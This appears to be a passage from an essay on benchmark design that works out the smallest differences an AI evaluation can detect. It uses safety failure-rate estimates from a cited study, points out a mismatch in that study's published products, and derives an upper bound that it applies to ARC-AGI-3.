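Where harm can be counted, estimates of use can help to set the smallest difference an evaluation should detect. Yu and colleagues assume a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, of which about 1% are relevant attacks, so each percentage point of failure rate means 360 failures a year. Their starting failure rate of 0.6% means 216 failures. If halving that number is worth the effort, the evaluator needs to detect a fall of 0.3 points, which takes about 7,800 items per system when each system is tested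 on a separate sample.

Such estimates are rough, as the researchers stress, and easy to get wrong. The researchers also multiply a model's failure rate in each of four categories by that category's share of real queries, but two of the published products don't match their inputs. The largest published product is 1.15%, for violence and extremism, and the one for sexual content is 0.12%. The inputs give 0.15% for violence and extremism and 0.90% for sexual content, which reverses their order. An evaluator who used the published numbers to decide where small differences matter most would have focused on the wrong category.

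#### Unknown future systems

A developer who publishes a benchmark today does not know how future systems will score on it or how often they will disagree, and the exact MDE depends on both. There is an upper limit that depends on neither. For pass-or-fail items and separate samples, p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so

MDE ≤ 1.98 / √n

when each system answers n independent items once. A paired comparison does at least as well, provided the systems tend to fail on the same items rather than on opposite ones. The limit leaves out judge errors and training seeds, and it applies to differences in percentage points, not to the share of headroom closed. Within those bounds, a developer can publish it before any system has taken the test.

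The objection is much stronger against a rule that requires current systems to differ significantly. Such a rule would have rejected ARC-AGI-3 because the first scores were so close to zero that there was almost no gap to test. The formula gives a limit of 27 points for ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games, so users would have known at the start that only a very large difference was sure to be detected. Scores later rose by more than twice that limit.
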